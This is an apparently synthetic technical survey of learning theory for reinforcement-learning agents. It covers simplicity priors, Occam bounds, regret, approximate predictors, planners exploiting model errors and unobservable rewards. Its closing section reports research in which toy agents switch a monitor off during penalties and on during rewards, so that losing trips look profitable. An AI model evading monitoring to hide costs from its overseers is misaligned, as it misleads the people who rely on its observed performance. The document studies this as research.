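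Suppose hypothesis B is true in the original row of eight states, so the rewards alternate up to state 5 and are 0 after that. B takes 10 bits, so the bound is 6.9. After five visits, the agent assigns a 93 percent probability to a reward of 1 in state 6. If it enters state 6, the mistake adds 1.7 to the total, and the agent corrects its estimates for the states beyond. If it never goes past state 5, the mistake adds nothing to the total, and the estimate stays at 93 percent.

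The prior at least gives the agent's mixture a definite estimate for state 6, which a predictor trained on recorded experience may lack. Suwandi shows that such a predictor can achieve the lowest possible loss on its training data while predicting anything for situations not in the data.

### Right about what it does, wrong about what it avoids

An agent chooses between policies by comparing their values, so errors in values matter more than errors in single predictions. Leike proves that if the true environment has positive prior weight, the value that the mixture assigns to the policy the agent follows converges to that policy's true value with probability 1. The proof uses a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which shows that dominance makes the mixture's probabilities for the entire future, not just the next step, converge to the true ones. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error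 in the value can't exceed the error in those probabilities.

This is *on-policy* convergence, which concerns what follows the actions the agent takes. It also holds for an agent that uses only the minimum description length hypothesis, although the agent may keep switching hypotheses forever. There is no matching *off-policy* result for actions the agent doesn't take, because it gets no evidence about them.

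In Suwandi's example, a "safe" action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. An "explore" action gives the same reward with probability 0.9, but the agent's learned model estimates this probability as 0.1, so the agent always chooses the safe action. The model is exactly right about the action the agent takes, yet the agent receives on average 0.4 less reward per choice than it would by exploring.

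Suwandi's example uses a faulty model, but a Bayesian agent with only two hypotheses, one of them true, can make the same mistake. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment with six states in a line. The agent starts in state 1, where the reward is 0. States 2 to 5 each give a reward of −1. State 6 gives +1 in one version of the environment and −1 in the other.

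Suppose the agent gives each environment a weight of one half and uses a discount factor of 0.9, with values scaled by 1 − γ as before. If the reward in state 6 is +1, walking there and staying is worth 0.31. But the agent considers it equally likely that the reward is −1, in which case it would have to walk back. It values the walk at −0.15 overall, so it stays in state 1, where the value is 0. It would walk to state 6 only if its discount factor were above about 0.93.

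Here the true environment has a prior weight of one half, so the central bound is 0.69. The agent's total error is zero, since it predicts a reward of 0 in state 1 and gets it every time, so a tighter bound on prediction errors would not help. Leike notes that on-policy convergence covers every action if the agent explores enough, because it then takes each one sometimes. A later section describes priors that discourage exploration far more strongly than this one.

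### The Occam bound

The theorems give a direct guarantee for unvisited states in one setting, which requires someone other than the agent to choose at random which states it observes.

Suppose a building has a million rooms, each with a fixed reward of 0 or 1. An agent sees the rewards in 1,000 rooms drawn uniformly at random, with replacement, and finds a hypothesis that fits them all and can be described in 20 bits. With 95 percent confidence, the hypothesis is wrong about at most 1.7 percent of the rooms in the building.

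The result goes back to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, who showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that an efficient method for finding nearly the shortest hypothesis that fits any data is also an efficient method for learning to predict. In general, suppose someone draws m labelled states independently from a fixed distribution. With probability at least 1 − d, any hypothesis of k bits that fits them is wrong about at most a fraction

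ε = (k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m

of the states from the same distribution. For k = 20, m = 1,000 and d = 0.05, this is (13.9 + 3.0)/1,000, or 1.7 percent.

Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* gives a short proof. If a hypothesis is wrong about more than a fraction ε of the states, each draw has a chance greater than ε of exposing it, so the chance that it fits all m draws is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most 2ᵏ hypotheses of k bits, so the chance that any bad one fits the data is at most 2ᵏ e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to d and solving for ε gives the formula. To cover descriptions of every length, one allows each k-bit hypothesis a failure probability of d × 2^(−k). By Kraft's inequality, these probabilities add up to at most d.

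The hypothesis fits every room the agent has seen, so all its errors are in unseen rooms. It makes at most about 16,900 errors across at least 999,000 unseen rooms. This bound only requires the agent to find a short hypothesis that fits. Unlike the central bound, it does not assume that the true rewards follow a rule in the agent's language.

This is why the bound doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch count. If coin flips decided the rewards, the chance that some 20-bit hypothesis would fit 1,000 different rooms would be at most 2²⁰/2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. A list of all the rewards would fit, but it takes at least a million bits. For a list that long, the formula gives an upper bound on the error of 693 times the whole building, so it doesn't limit the error.

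Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, solve the formula for a sufficient number of draws. For 20-bit hypotheses, an error of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, that number is 1,686. They also point out that a wasteful notation lengthens descriptions and so weakens the guarantee without changing what the hypotheses predict. Their version of the theorem replaces the length of a description with its Kolmogorov complexity.

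*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* objects to treating such theorems as a proof of Occam's razor, because they concern how well a rule predicts new cases, not which theory is true. The objection seems right, since the 20-bit hypothesis may be wrong about thousands of rooms. The proof doesn't depend on brevity either. It would work with any weights that add up to at most 1 and are fixed before anyone sees the data, so a long hypothesis with a large weight would get the same guarantee as a short one.

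Finding a short hypothesis can require a very large search. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, consider programs of 20 symbols from an alphabet of 10. By their version of the bound, 1,000 examples keep the error below 6 percent with 95 percent confidence, but there are 10²⁰ programs to try. They instead have a language model propose programs and select the one with the fewest errors on held-out examples. On problems such as testing whether a number is prime, this often recovers the exact rule from 200 labelled examples.

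Many of the programs they found also work on inputs much longer than any in the examples. The Occam bound does not cover those inputs, because they come from a different distribution. An exactly correct rule would work on them too, but the agent can't determine from the bound whether its rule is exactly correct or only right in 98 percent of cases like those it has seen.

### When the agent picks the rooms

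An agent that collects its own data by moving around breaks the assumptions of the Occam bound in two ways. First, its observations are not independent. The proof multiplies by 1 − ε once per draw, which requires each draw to have an independent chance of exposing a bad hypothesis. If the agent spends 1,000 steps in one corridor, a hypothesis that is right about the corridor and wrong about the rest of the building will fit all 1,000 observations.

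The second problem arises even if the data are perfectly random. Suppose the agent's hypothesis wrongly predicts a reward of 1 in each of 1,000 rooms, and correctly predicts a reward of 0 in the rest of the million. It is wrong about only 0.1 percent of the rooms, which is well within the limit, and it has a 37 percent chance of fitting 1,000 random draws. But an agent seeking rewards will go straight to one of the 1,000 rooms where the hypothesis is wrong.

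Suwandi describes the same tendency in agents that plan with a learned model, which tend to go where the model is too optimistic. A low average error over the building does not protect the agent, because it does not choose rooms at random. It would be protected if it kept receiving random rooms and only had to predict their rewards.

The agent discovers this kind of error the first time it visits one of the 1,000 rooms, which refutes the hypothesis. If the true rule takes k bits to describe, the mixture makes at most k wrong guesses. The opposite error is harder to correct. A hypothesis that wrongly predicts 0 in 1,000 rooms whose reward is 1 is just as accurate on average, but the agent has no reason to enter those rooms and discover the mistake.

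### Environments built from laws

Optimism deals with this opposite error by making the agent visit any state that might be good. Sunehag and Hutter study an agent that has a finite list of deterministic environments, one of which is true. The agent picks the environment with the highest value among those it has not yet refuted. It follows the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts it, then picks again.

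The agent may never learn which environment is true. But once the contradictions stop, it gets the value that its chosen environment predicts, and no environment left on the list offers a higher value. The true environment is still on the list, so the agent's policy is optimal from that point on. The agent may remain wrong about states it never enters, but those states can't be good enough to make a different policy better.

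Reaching that point can take a long time. A loss of more than a small amount ε can occur only shortly before a contradiction, and each contradiction removes at least one environment. With discount factor γ, the number of steps with such a loss is at most

(number of environments − 1) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

The row of eight states has 256 possible environments. For γ = 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 in the discounted sum, the bound is 255 × 46, or about 11,700 steps. Each added state doubles the number of possible environments, so the bound soon becomes too large to be useful.

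To improve it, Sunehag and Hutter build environments out of *laws*. A law predicts some features of the next observation, but not necessarily all of them. A set of laws defines an environment if the laws never contradict one another and together predict every feature in every situation. In their example, the observation is a fixed list of m binary features. There are 2ᵐ such environments, but 2m laws, two for each feature, are enough to build them all.

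This helps because one observation can refute a law and every environment that uses it. In the bound, the number of environments minus 1 becomes the number of laws minus the smallest number needed for a complete environment. For the row, one law can describe how the agent moves, and 16 others can each give a reward for one state, such as "state 3 has a reward of 1". A complete environment needs 9 of these 17 laws, so at most 8 contradictions can occur, and the limit falls from about 11,700 steps to 368.

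With these laws, the agent still learns nothing about the reward in state 6 until it goes there, because each reward law covers a single state. Broader laws would let it learn about state 6 from other states. Suppose the only reward laws are "even states have a reward of 1", "even states have a reward of 0" and the same two for odd states. Together with the law of movement, they generate four environments, and at most two contradictions can occur. The agent can now infer the reward in state 6 from a visit to state 2, because the designer included no law that separates the two states. If hypothesis B is true, the true environment is not among the four and the guarantee no longer applies.

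All these bounds compare the agent with the best it could still achieve from its current position. Sunehag and Hutter warn that an agent can satisfy such a bound by destroying itself, since every policy is then equally good. They also cite Hutter's example in which one action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to the minimum. No agent can guarantee a good outcome there, because it has no way of knowing which action is which.

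### Why regret bounds come out weak

*Regret* is a stricter measure because it includes the reward lost to early mistakes. It is the difference between the reward an agent collects and the reward it would have collected if it had known the true environment from the start. Leike considers the agent mentioned earlier, which follows the best policy for a randomly drawn hypothesis, and proves that its regret grows more slowly than time in environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Its average loss per step therefore goes to zero.

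That result includes no time bound. Explicit regret bounds for a simplicity prior are weak even after excluding all environments with traps, because of how the prior distributes its weight. Suppose a program template of length p leaves room for an arbitrary string of n bits. Each of the 2ⁿ resulting programs has a weight of about 2^(−p−n). Ignoring the few bits needed to specify n, their total weight is about 2^(−p). A short template therefore keeps a substantial share of the prior even when n is large.

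The lists of eight rewards form such a family in the eight-state row. Each list has 1/256 of the weight of hypothesis A, but there are 256 lists, so their total weight equals A's. Before its first observation, the agent therefore considers it as likely that the rewards are an arbitrary list as that they alternate.

Learning an arbitrary string can take a very large number of attempts. If a door opens only for one particular 20-bit code, an agent that has to find the code by trial and error needs about 524,000 attempts on average, while an agent that knows the true environment needs only one. Regret includes the whole difference. Since the prior also gives considerable weight to families of this kind for large n, any bound on the average regret under the prior has to allow for very large losses.

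One proposed remedy is to compare the agent with a less knowledgeable rival. The comparison uses *sophistication*, a concept from algorithmic statistics that separates the structure in an object from its arbitrary details. An object x can be produced by running a program Q on a string y. The core of x is the shortest such Q for which the lengths of Q and y add up to at most K(x) plus a constant. In the door example, the core is roughly the program that describes a door with a code, and y is the code.

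Grouping hypotheses by their cores combines most of the 2ⁿ environments from one template into a single hypothesis. The rival then starts with the information that the door has a code, but not the code itself, so it must search for the code as the agent does. This makes low regret achievable, but regret no longer includes the loss from that search.

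## How much of the guarantee survives when the predictor is only approximate?

No program can compute the universal mixture, so a real agent must use an approximation, such as a neural network trained to predict. If the approximation's average error is small, it predicts almost as well as the mixture on average over all environments. It can do far worse in a particular environment, and the worst-case extra error doubles with every bit of that environment's complexity. An agent that chooses its own actions may also reach situations for which it has little training data, which makes the problem worse.

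### A small average error

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor that learns from many sequences, each generated by an environment drawn from the prior. The predictor's loss on a sequence is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to that sequence. No predictor has a lower expected loss than the mixture ξ. Li and Teng assume that their predictor's total expected loss over the whole sequence is at most η bits higher than ξ's.

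If the true environment has a prior weight of w, they prove that

expected total squared error ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

where 1.1 is rounded. The first term resembles the bound for the exact mixture, while the second is the price of approximation. Under a universal prior, w is about 2^(−K) for an environment of complexity K, so the second term is of order η × 2^K. With η = 0.001 and w = 2⁻²⁰, the bound is about 1,170. For the exact mixture it was 13.9.

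### Why rare environments suffer

The expected loss weights each prediction by how often the predictor makes it, so errors that occur only in rare situations add almost nothing to the loss during training.

Suppose the row of states is endless, and the rewards in the first few dozen states already identify a rule with a weight of 2⁻²⁰. About one training sequence in a million begins with those rewards. Suppose also that an approximate predictor matches the exact mixture except after those rewards, when it predicts a reward of 1 with probability one half in each of the next 1,048 states. Each of these altered predictions adds at most one bit of loss when those rewards occur, and so at most 2⁻²⁰ bits to the expected loss. Together, all 1,048 add less than 0.001 bits.

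In the true environment the opening always occurs, so each spoiled prediction adds 0.5 to the squared error, for a total of 524. The agent still estimates the reward in each of those unvisited states as one half, even though it has seen enough to work out the reward.

This example needs an environment whose opening is about as improbable as the environment itself, and Li and Teng show that there are infinitely many. For each m, they use the strings that consist of m ones, a zero and then m arbitrary bits. There are 2ᵐ of these strings but fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, so at least one string y has no program that short. The environment outputs y and then zeros forever. None of the strings is the beginning of another, so by a standard coding theorem the mixture's probability for y is at most a constant times 2^(−K(y)). The environment's own weight is of the same order. The error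 can therefore reach the order of η × 2^K, and no better general bound is possible.

The proof picks a bad predictor for each environment. It shows that a small η does not rule out such predictors, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the extra error is at most 0.69η, or 0.0007 here. The spoiled predictor stays within this limit because an error of 524 in an environment with a weight of one in a million adds only 0.0005 to the average. This error would barely affect the score on a test that resembles the training data. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain how models can score well on average on benchmarks and still do badly on rare tasks.

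A designer who knows which rare environments matter can include more of them in training. If a family of environments makes up a share λ of the training data, the extra error averaged over that family is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was under the original prior. Li and Teng also analyse training on the p-th power of the loss, with p at least 2, which penalizes large losses more heavily. This shrinks the term η/w to its p-th root, with η measured in the new loss, but adds a term to the bound that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

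### When the agent chooses its actions

Suwandi extends these results to agents that act. The behaviour policy collects the training data, and the agent later follows a different policy. The stand-in predicts observations and rewards given the actions, and η is its excess loss under the behaviour policy.

The *policy coverage ratio* κ measures how far the agent's policy differs from the behaviour policy. It is the largest value, over all histories and next actions, of the agent's probability of getting there divided by the behaviour policy's, with environments drawn from the prior in both cases. If the agent always turns right at a junction where the behaviour policy turned right in a quarter of all episodes, and the policies otherwise agree, κ is 4. If the behaviour policy never turned right, κ is infinite.

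The excess loss η is a sum over histories and actions. Each term is the probability of reaching that history and action under the behaviour policy, times the divergence between the stand-in's prediction and the mixture's. Replacing the behaviour policy with the agent's policy raises each probability by a factor of at most κ, and replacing the mixture with the true environment raises it by a further factor of at most 1/w, because of dominance. For a particular environment, the sum is therefore at most κη/w.

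The squared error is at most ln 2 times the divergence, so the squared differences between stand-in and mixture add up to at most (ln 2)κη/w. The mixture's own errors add up to at most (ln 2) log₂(1/w). The two kinds of error may point in the same direction, in which case their combined square can be twice the sum of their squares. Since w is at least 2^(−K) in Suwandi's universal mixture,

expected total squared error ≤ (2 ln 2) × (K + κη2^K)

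For η = 0.001, κ = 4 and K = 20, the term κη2^K is about 4,194 and the whole bound is about 5,842. The squared error of a single prediction is never more than 2, so the total over H steps can't exceed 2H. The bound is therefore uninformative for episodes shorter than about 2,900 steps. Suwandi also gives a tighter form, which comes to about 3,323 and is uninformative below about 1,660 steps. Reducing κη2^K to 1 would require an η of about 0.00000024 bits.

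### When the two kinds of rarity multiply

The factor κ accounts for how rare an action is, and 2^K for how rare an environment is. The bound multiplies them, but an agent is not always subject to both.

Suppose a sign in a building shows a 20-bit code that identifies the environment, and the behaviour policy opened a certain door in one episode out of four. If the sign hangs at the entrance, the agent reads it, opens the door and then has to predict the rewards inside. Only about one training episode in 4.2 million had both this code and the door open, so the full factor of 4 × 2²⁰ applies.

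If no sign exists and nothing else distinguishes the environments before the last prediction, a quarter of all training episodes contain the same situation, so the factor is 4 however rare the true environment is.

If the sign hangs just behind the door, the agent takes the rare action before it gets the rare observation. Only the factor of 4 applies to predicting what the sign will show. The full factor applies again to every later prediction, because by then the agent has both opened the door and read the code.

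Suwandi proves that this holds in general. At each point, the relevant factor is the policy ratio multiplied by the ratio of the true environment's current weight to its prior weight, w. The second ratio is 1 while the agent has learned nothing about its environment, and 1/w once the agent is certain which environment it is in.

The worst case occurs even within a single universal mixture. For one fixed pair of policies, Suwandi finds infinitely many computable environments in which the extra error is of order κη2^K, using the same kind of hard-to-describe opening as Li and Teng. The approximate predictor can be a finite table of probabilities, so requiring it to be computable does not remove the extra error.

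### From predictions to plans

An agent compares values rather than single predictions, and for values Suwandi has a more useful bound. Let the return of an episode lie between 0 and 1, and choose a number c of at least 1. Call a branch poorly covered if the agent reaches it more than c times as often as the behaviour policy did, and let δ be the probability that the agent enters such a branch during an episode. The value that the stand-in assigns to the agent's policy then differs from the value that the exact mixture assigns to it by at most

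δ + √((ln 2)cη/2)

For η = 0.001 and c = 4, the square root is 0.037. If the chance of entering a poorly covered branch is 1 percent, the value is off by at most 0.047, even if κ is infinite.

The proof uses an imaginary predictor that matches the mixture until the agent first enters a poorly covered branch, and matches the stand-in from then on. It differs from the mixture only in episodes where the agent enters such a branch, which accounts for δ. Up to that point, no branch is more than c times as common as in training, so the imaginary predictor's divergence from the stand-in is at most cη. Pinsker's inequality converts that divergence into the square root.

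Neither part can be dropped. Suppose the behaviour policy always took a safe action with a return of 0, and the agent takes an untried action with probability q. The untried action returns 1, but the approximate predictor predicts 0. The predictor made no errors on its training data, so η is 0, but its estimate of the agent's value is off by exactly q.

The square root matters when two options are nearly tied. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.50 and a risky one with probability 0.48, but the stand-in predicts 0.52 for the risky one. If the behaviour policy took the risky action a quarter of the time, η is about 0.00115, and the agent picks the risky action and loses 0.02. Halving the differences from 0.50, to a true probability of 0.49 and a prediction of 0.51, cuts η to a quarter, 0.00029, but only halves the loss. With further halvings the loss keeps shrinking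 more slowly than η, so no bound proportional to η can hold in general.

When the agent uses the stand-in to choose a policy, its loss is at most the value error for the policy it picks plus the value error for the best policy. If κ is at most 4 for every policy on a finite list, this bound is 0.074. If the best value on the list exceeds every lower value by more than 0.074, the agent loses nothing.

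These bounds contain no factor of 2^K because they compare the stand-in with the mixture, not with the true environment. For example, if two environments are equally likely, and the first rewards only action 0 and the second only action 1, the mixture values both actions at one half. An exact planner that breaks ties in favour of action 0 takes action 0, but an agent using a stand-in that slightly overrates action 1 takes action 1. The average reward over both environments is the same, but in the first environment the agent loses the entire reward.

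### Why planners find the optimistic errors

An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted return tends to pick one whose prediction is too high. Suppose eight states each have a true expected reward of 0.5, and the agent's estimate for each is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is 0.6 unless all eight are too low, which happens once in 256 cases. So the agent nearly always overestimates the reward of the state it picks.

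*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this effect in policies derived from data and notes that it occurs even if the model is very accurate on that data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model".

More options make the problem worse. In one of Suwandi's examples, here with 20 steps, the agent chooses left or right at each step and receives a reward only at the end. Every plan gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, except "always left", which does so with probability one quarter. The approximate predictor is right about every other plan but predicts three quarters for "always left". Random behaviour follows that plan about once in a million episodes, so η is only 0.0000008. The planner picks "always left" because it has the highest predicted reward, and loses a quarter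 in expected reward. "Always left" is also one of the simplest plans to describe, so a plan can have a short description and still be rare in the training data.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies errors in a model of how states change, when the rewards are known. The paper defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. If policies may vary over time without restriction, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly, or either its ranking or the true ranking treats all policies as equal. The theorem does not quantify the resulting loss, and the reversed policies need not include the one a planner would choose.

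*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the returns that several planners predicted with the returns they received. Every planner predicted too much, by 2.05 to 2.19 at a planning horizon of 10 and by 2.41 to 2.56 at a horizon of 30. Some excess was expected, because the value estimates had been fitted to the upper part of the data. The planner that relies only on gradients was the least optimistic at a horizon of 10 but the most optimistic at horizons of 20 and 30. The paper found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with random sampling exploits the model more than sampling alone does. It is therefore unclear how much of the optimism came from the search for good plans.

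### Does any predictor meet the assumption?

All of these bounds assume a known limit on η, the difference between the model's loss and the mixture's loss. Nobody has shown that a deployed model satisfies such a limit. Measuring a model's loss is not enough to determine η when the mixture is the universal one, because nobody can compute the universal mixture's loss.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior. They describe a text by a program that contains the text compressed by the trained model, so a lower loss makes the program shorter. But they build the model's weights into the universal machine, so the weights add nothing to the program's length. Simplicity is then relative to a machine chosen after training. They also give no value for η.

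Limited memory can keep η high however long training lasts. If an environment shows the result of a fair coin flip and later repeats it, a predictor that no longer has the result in memory loses one bit, so η is at least 1. Limited data can make η infinite, because a predictor whose training data by chance contained only zeros may give a 1 zero probability. Li and Teng handle this by measuring the stand-in's distance from the mixture in squared error instead. The average extra error is then at most the error from the model class and imperfect optimisation, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences.

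For the universal mixture, no computable predictor can keep η bounded over an unlimited future. Suwandi proves this by constructing a sequence in which each next bit is the one the predictor gives the lower probability, up to a small rounding error. A program can compute this sequence, so the mixture gives it some positive weight, and the predictor's excess loss grows at least in proportion to that weight times the sequence's length. A real predictor can therefore satisfy the assumption only up to some finite horizon.

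### Speed priors

Another approach is to choose a prior whose mixture a program can compute. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one in 2002, the *speed prior*, which gives less weight to slow programs. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies it and a variant that divides each program's usual weight by its running time. In the variant, running for a million steps reduces a program's weight about as much as adding 20 bits to its length.

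They prove that the variant predicts well in any environment whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the sequence length n. In deterministic environments, the number of wrong guesses is at most of order log n. This bound grows with n, whereas the universal mixture's was fixed, because the true program keeps losing weight as its running time grows. In noisy environments, the extra loss is at most of order √(n log n). For Schmidhuber's original prior, they prove the logarithmic bound in deterministic environments, but the noisy case is open.

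Both priors are computable, but in the worst case the known methods take exponential time for the original and doubly exponential time for the variant. Neither can be computed in polynomial time. The proof again uses a sequence in which the next symbol is always the one to which the predictor assigns lower probability. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, so would the program that generates this sequence. The predictor would then be wrong at every step, which contradicts the bound of about log n mistakes.

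### Approximate minimum description length

An agent can also search for a single short hypothesis, as in MDL, and accept one that is not quite the shortest. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) proves that the total error is finite for exact MDL, but even then its bounds are exponentially worse than those for the mixture.

*Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (Li, Teng et al., 2026) studies the case where the search always ends within C bits of the best total length. The total squared error stays finite, at most 336 × 2^C/w, so each extra bit of slack doubles the bound. The paper also shows that the error itself can grow this way in the worst case.

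The agent has to count the hypothesis's full length. If it multiplies that length by 0.9 and then observes n fair coin flips, writing the flips into the hypothesis counts as about 0.9n bits, while leaving them as noise counts as n bits. The agent may therefore keep choosing hypotheses that encode the past flips and make a confident but worthless prediction about the next one.

A percentage tolerance also fails, because the permitted gap grows with the data. Suppose the agent accepts any total code length within 1 percent of the shortest. A hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 55 percent needs only about 0.7 percent more bits than the true hypothesis to encode fair flips, so the agent may keep using it indefinitely.

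Even a fixed slack can change the estimate for state 6 in the row of eight. Hypothesis A takes 6 bits and predicts a reward of 1 there, while hypothesis B takes 10 bits and predicts 0. With a slack of 4 bits, the agent may pick B. If it enters state 6 and finds a reward of 1, it has to drop B. If it stays away because it expects 0, it never corrects the estimate, and its total error still stays within the bound.

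## Which unseen rewards can no evidence settle?

An agent that can observe rewards can learn the reward in an unvisited state by going there. No action can settle a reward if the environment never reveals it, or if the agent must infer it from a person's behaviour alone. In both cases, several reward functions predict exactly the same data, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged from the prior. A simplicity prior still produces an estimate, but no later observation can correct it.

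### A reward that never appears

Suppose the agent in the row of eight can enter state 6 but never sees the reward there. It then finds a reward of 0 in state 7 and 1 in state 8. These observations rule out hypotheses B and C and all but two of the lists. Hypothesis A remains, with a weight of 256, along with a list that agrees with A everywhere and a list that differs from A only in state 6. The probability of a reward of 1 in state 6 rises from 93 percent to 257/258, or 99.6 percent.

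So the rewards in other states can count as evidence about state 6, but the hypotheses that remain disagree only about a reward the agent cannot see. The odds of 257 to 1 come entirely from the lengths of their descriptions, and a thousand more walks along the row would not change them. If the reward in state 6 is actually 0, the agent stays almost certain of the wrong answer. The bounds on total prediction error don't help, because they cover only what the agent observes, and it can perfectly predict that it will not see the reward in state 6.

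*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which the agent can't learn anything. The environment has a starting state with reward 1/2, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. The agent has two actions and always receives the same observation. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad one, and under the other hypothesis the actions are swapped. The agent knows the reward of each state and can move freely between the good and bad states, but it can't tell which of the two it is in.

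With a discount factor of 0.9 and values scaled by 1 − γ, an agent that knows the true hypothesis gets a value of 0.95. An agent that considers both equally likely expects 0.5, whatever it does. If one hypothesis is two bits shorter, a simplicity prior gives it a weight of 4/5. The agent then always takes the action that is best under the shorter hypothesis and expects an average reward of 0.8 on every step after the first. If the other hypothesis is true, the agent gets 0 on all those steps and never learns that the shorter one is false.

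Kosoy shows that one possible repair, treating the agent's expected reward as the actual reward, leaves the expected value of every policy unchanged but distorts regret, which compares the agent with one that knows the true environment. With equal weights in the example, the expected reward is 1/2 at every step. The better-informed agent would then also score 1/2 at every step, and the regret would fall to zero without the agent doing any better.

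### Rewards defined by observable consequences

Kosoy attributes the problem to the good and bad states having different rewards but no observable difference. She proposes attaching rewards to what the agent could observe from a state onward, instead of to the state's label in a model.

An *instrumental state* specifies the probability of each sequence of future observations, given each sequence of actions. If two states give the same probabilities under every policy, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. In the example, the good and bad states both lead to the same observation forever, so they count as one state, which rules out the reward function that caused the problem.

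Kosoy places two more conditions on rewards. They must be continuous, so that differences the agent would observe only in the very distant future have little effect on them. They must also average across mixtures of states. For example, if a state behaves exactly like a coin flip between two other states, its reward must be the average of theirs, since no experiment could tell it from the coin flip.

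Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, once. A light comes on with probability p after the first button and q after the second. The mixture condition allows a reward of (p + q)/2, which the agent can estimate by choosing a button at random and scoring 1 if the light comes on and 0 if it doesn't. This estimate is crude but right on average. The condition rules out a reward of p × q. Under that rule, a coin flip between a state with p = q = 1 and a state with p = q = 0 has an average reward of 1/2, but it behaves like a state with p = q = 1/2, whose reward would be 1/4.

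Kosoy proves that such an experiment exists for every reward function between 0 and 1 that meets the conditions. The experiment ends with probability 1 in every environment, and the agent can use its observations to compute a score whose expected value is exactly the reward of the state in which the experiment began. The proof first approximates the reward by one that depends on only a limited number of future steps, then adds ever smaller corrections that depend on steps further ahead. The approximation and each correction have their own experiment of fixed length. The agent picks one of these pieces at random, with larger pieces more likely, runs its experiment and scales the result to make up for the pieces it skipped. Because of the scaling, a single score can be anywhere between −2 and 2.

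An experiment may ruin what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent whose goal is to make paperclips by operating levers on a closed box containing scrap metal and mechanical arms. Opening a shutter shows the agent what it has made, but also sends the arms into chaotic motion that ruins the work. The agent therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and earn rewards it doesn't see.

### The price of experiments

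Kosoy also bounds the regret of an agent that must run experiments to estimate its rewards. The agent can see which state it is in but doesn't yet know how that state affects its reward. One of her examples is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by sight but must weigh some balls to learn which metal is heavier.

The agent draws a hypothesis according to its current weights and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a random length of time. It then runs a reward experiment before drawing a new hypothesis. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the regret per step shrinks roughly like the cube root of 1 − γ, ignoring a logarithmic factor. When the agent sees its rewards directly, the corresponding bound shrinks like the square root. If γ goes from 0.999 to 0.999999, the cube root falls by a factor of 10 and the square root by a factor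 of about 32.

The bound also grows with the following quantities:

- the longest expected duration of a reward experiment
- the largest long-run advantage that one starting state can have over another
- two measures of how varied the possible reward functions are

The variety of possible rules of movement affects a smaller term but not the leading one. Kosoy warns that the smaller term may matter in practice.

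The bound assumes that the environment has no traps, meaning that the total loss from starting in a bad state stays limited as γ approaches 1. Kosoy points out that the agent's own destruction usually breaks this assumption and creates a further problem for rewards defined by observations. For example, a robot bodyguard might be able to save someone only by blocking a bullet with its body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, all the futures in which it no longer exists are one instrumental state with one reward, so the reward can't depend on whether the person survived.

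A simplicity prior might avoid this problem by accident. For a robot connected to a camera, the shortest program that produces its observations may continue the video of the room after the robot has shut down. The robot would then expect to keep seeing the room, and its reward could depend on what it would see. Kosoy considers this solution too fragile to rely on.

The experiments can estimate a state's reward only if the agent already has the correct rule for turning observable consequences into rewards. A designer may have specified rewards for only some instrumental states. Kosoy suggests using Occam's razor to extend them to the rest, by finding the shortest program that computes a suitable experiment and its score, but leaves the idea for future work. If two extensions agree on every state the designer specified, experiments can estimate the reward under each but can't show which one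 the designer meant.

### Environments with a monitor

In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) instead allow for rewards that may be impossible to observe, and ask when an agent can still learn to act well.

A *monitored Markov decision process* consists of an environment and a monitor, each with its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the agent chooses an action for each, and it tries to maximise the sum of both rewards. It sees the monitor's reward, which may be a penalty for being watched. Instead of the environment's reward, it sees whatever the monitor passes on, which may be blank. The monitor never changes the environment's reward, just as the supervisor's leaving didn't change the task in the earlier example.

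A blank is therefore different from a reward of 0, and an agent that confuses the two can choose badly. In one example, a trip from state B to state A and back brings rewards of −10 and +2, while a trip from B to C and back brings −1 and +1. The agent can choose at each move whether to be monitored, and monitoring doesn't change the rewards. If it reads blanks as zeros, it can switch off the monitor for the −10 and switch it on for the +2. The trip to A then seems to be worth 2, more than the trip to C, although it loses 8.

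Parisi and colleagues found the same behaviour on a grid of nine cells, where the goal gives a reward of 1 and some cells carry a penalty of 10. An agent that treated blanks as zeros walked across the penalty cells with monitoring off. Another agent, which skipped its learning update whenever it received a blank, came to accept a penalty for being monitored at every step. In a version of the grid where a button controlled the monitor, this agent moved at random whenever the monitor was off. An agent that filled in the blanks from a table of average observed rewards learned the optimal policy in all three versions of the task.

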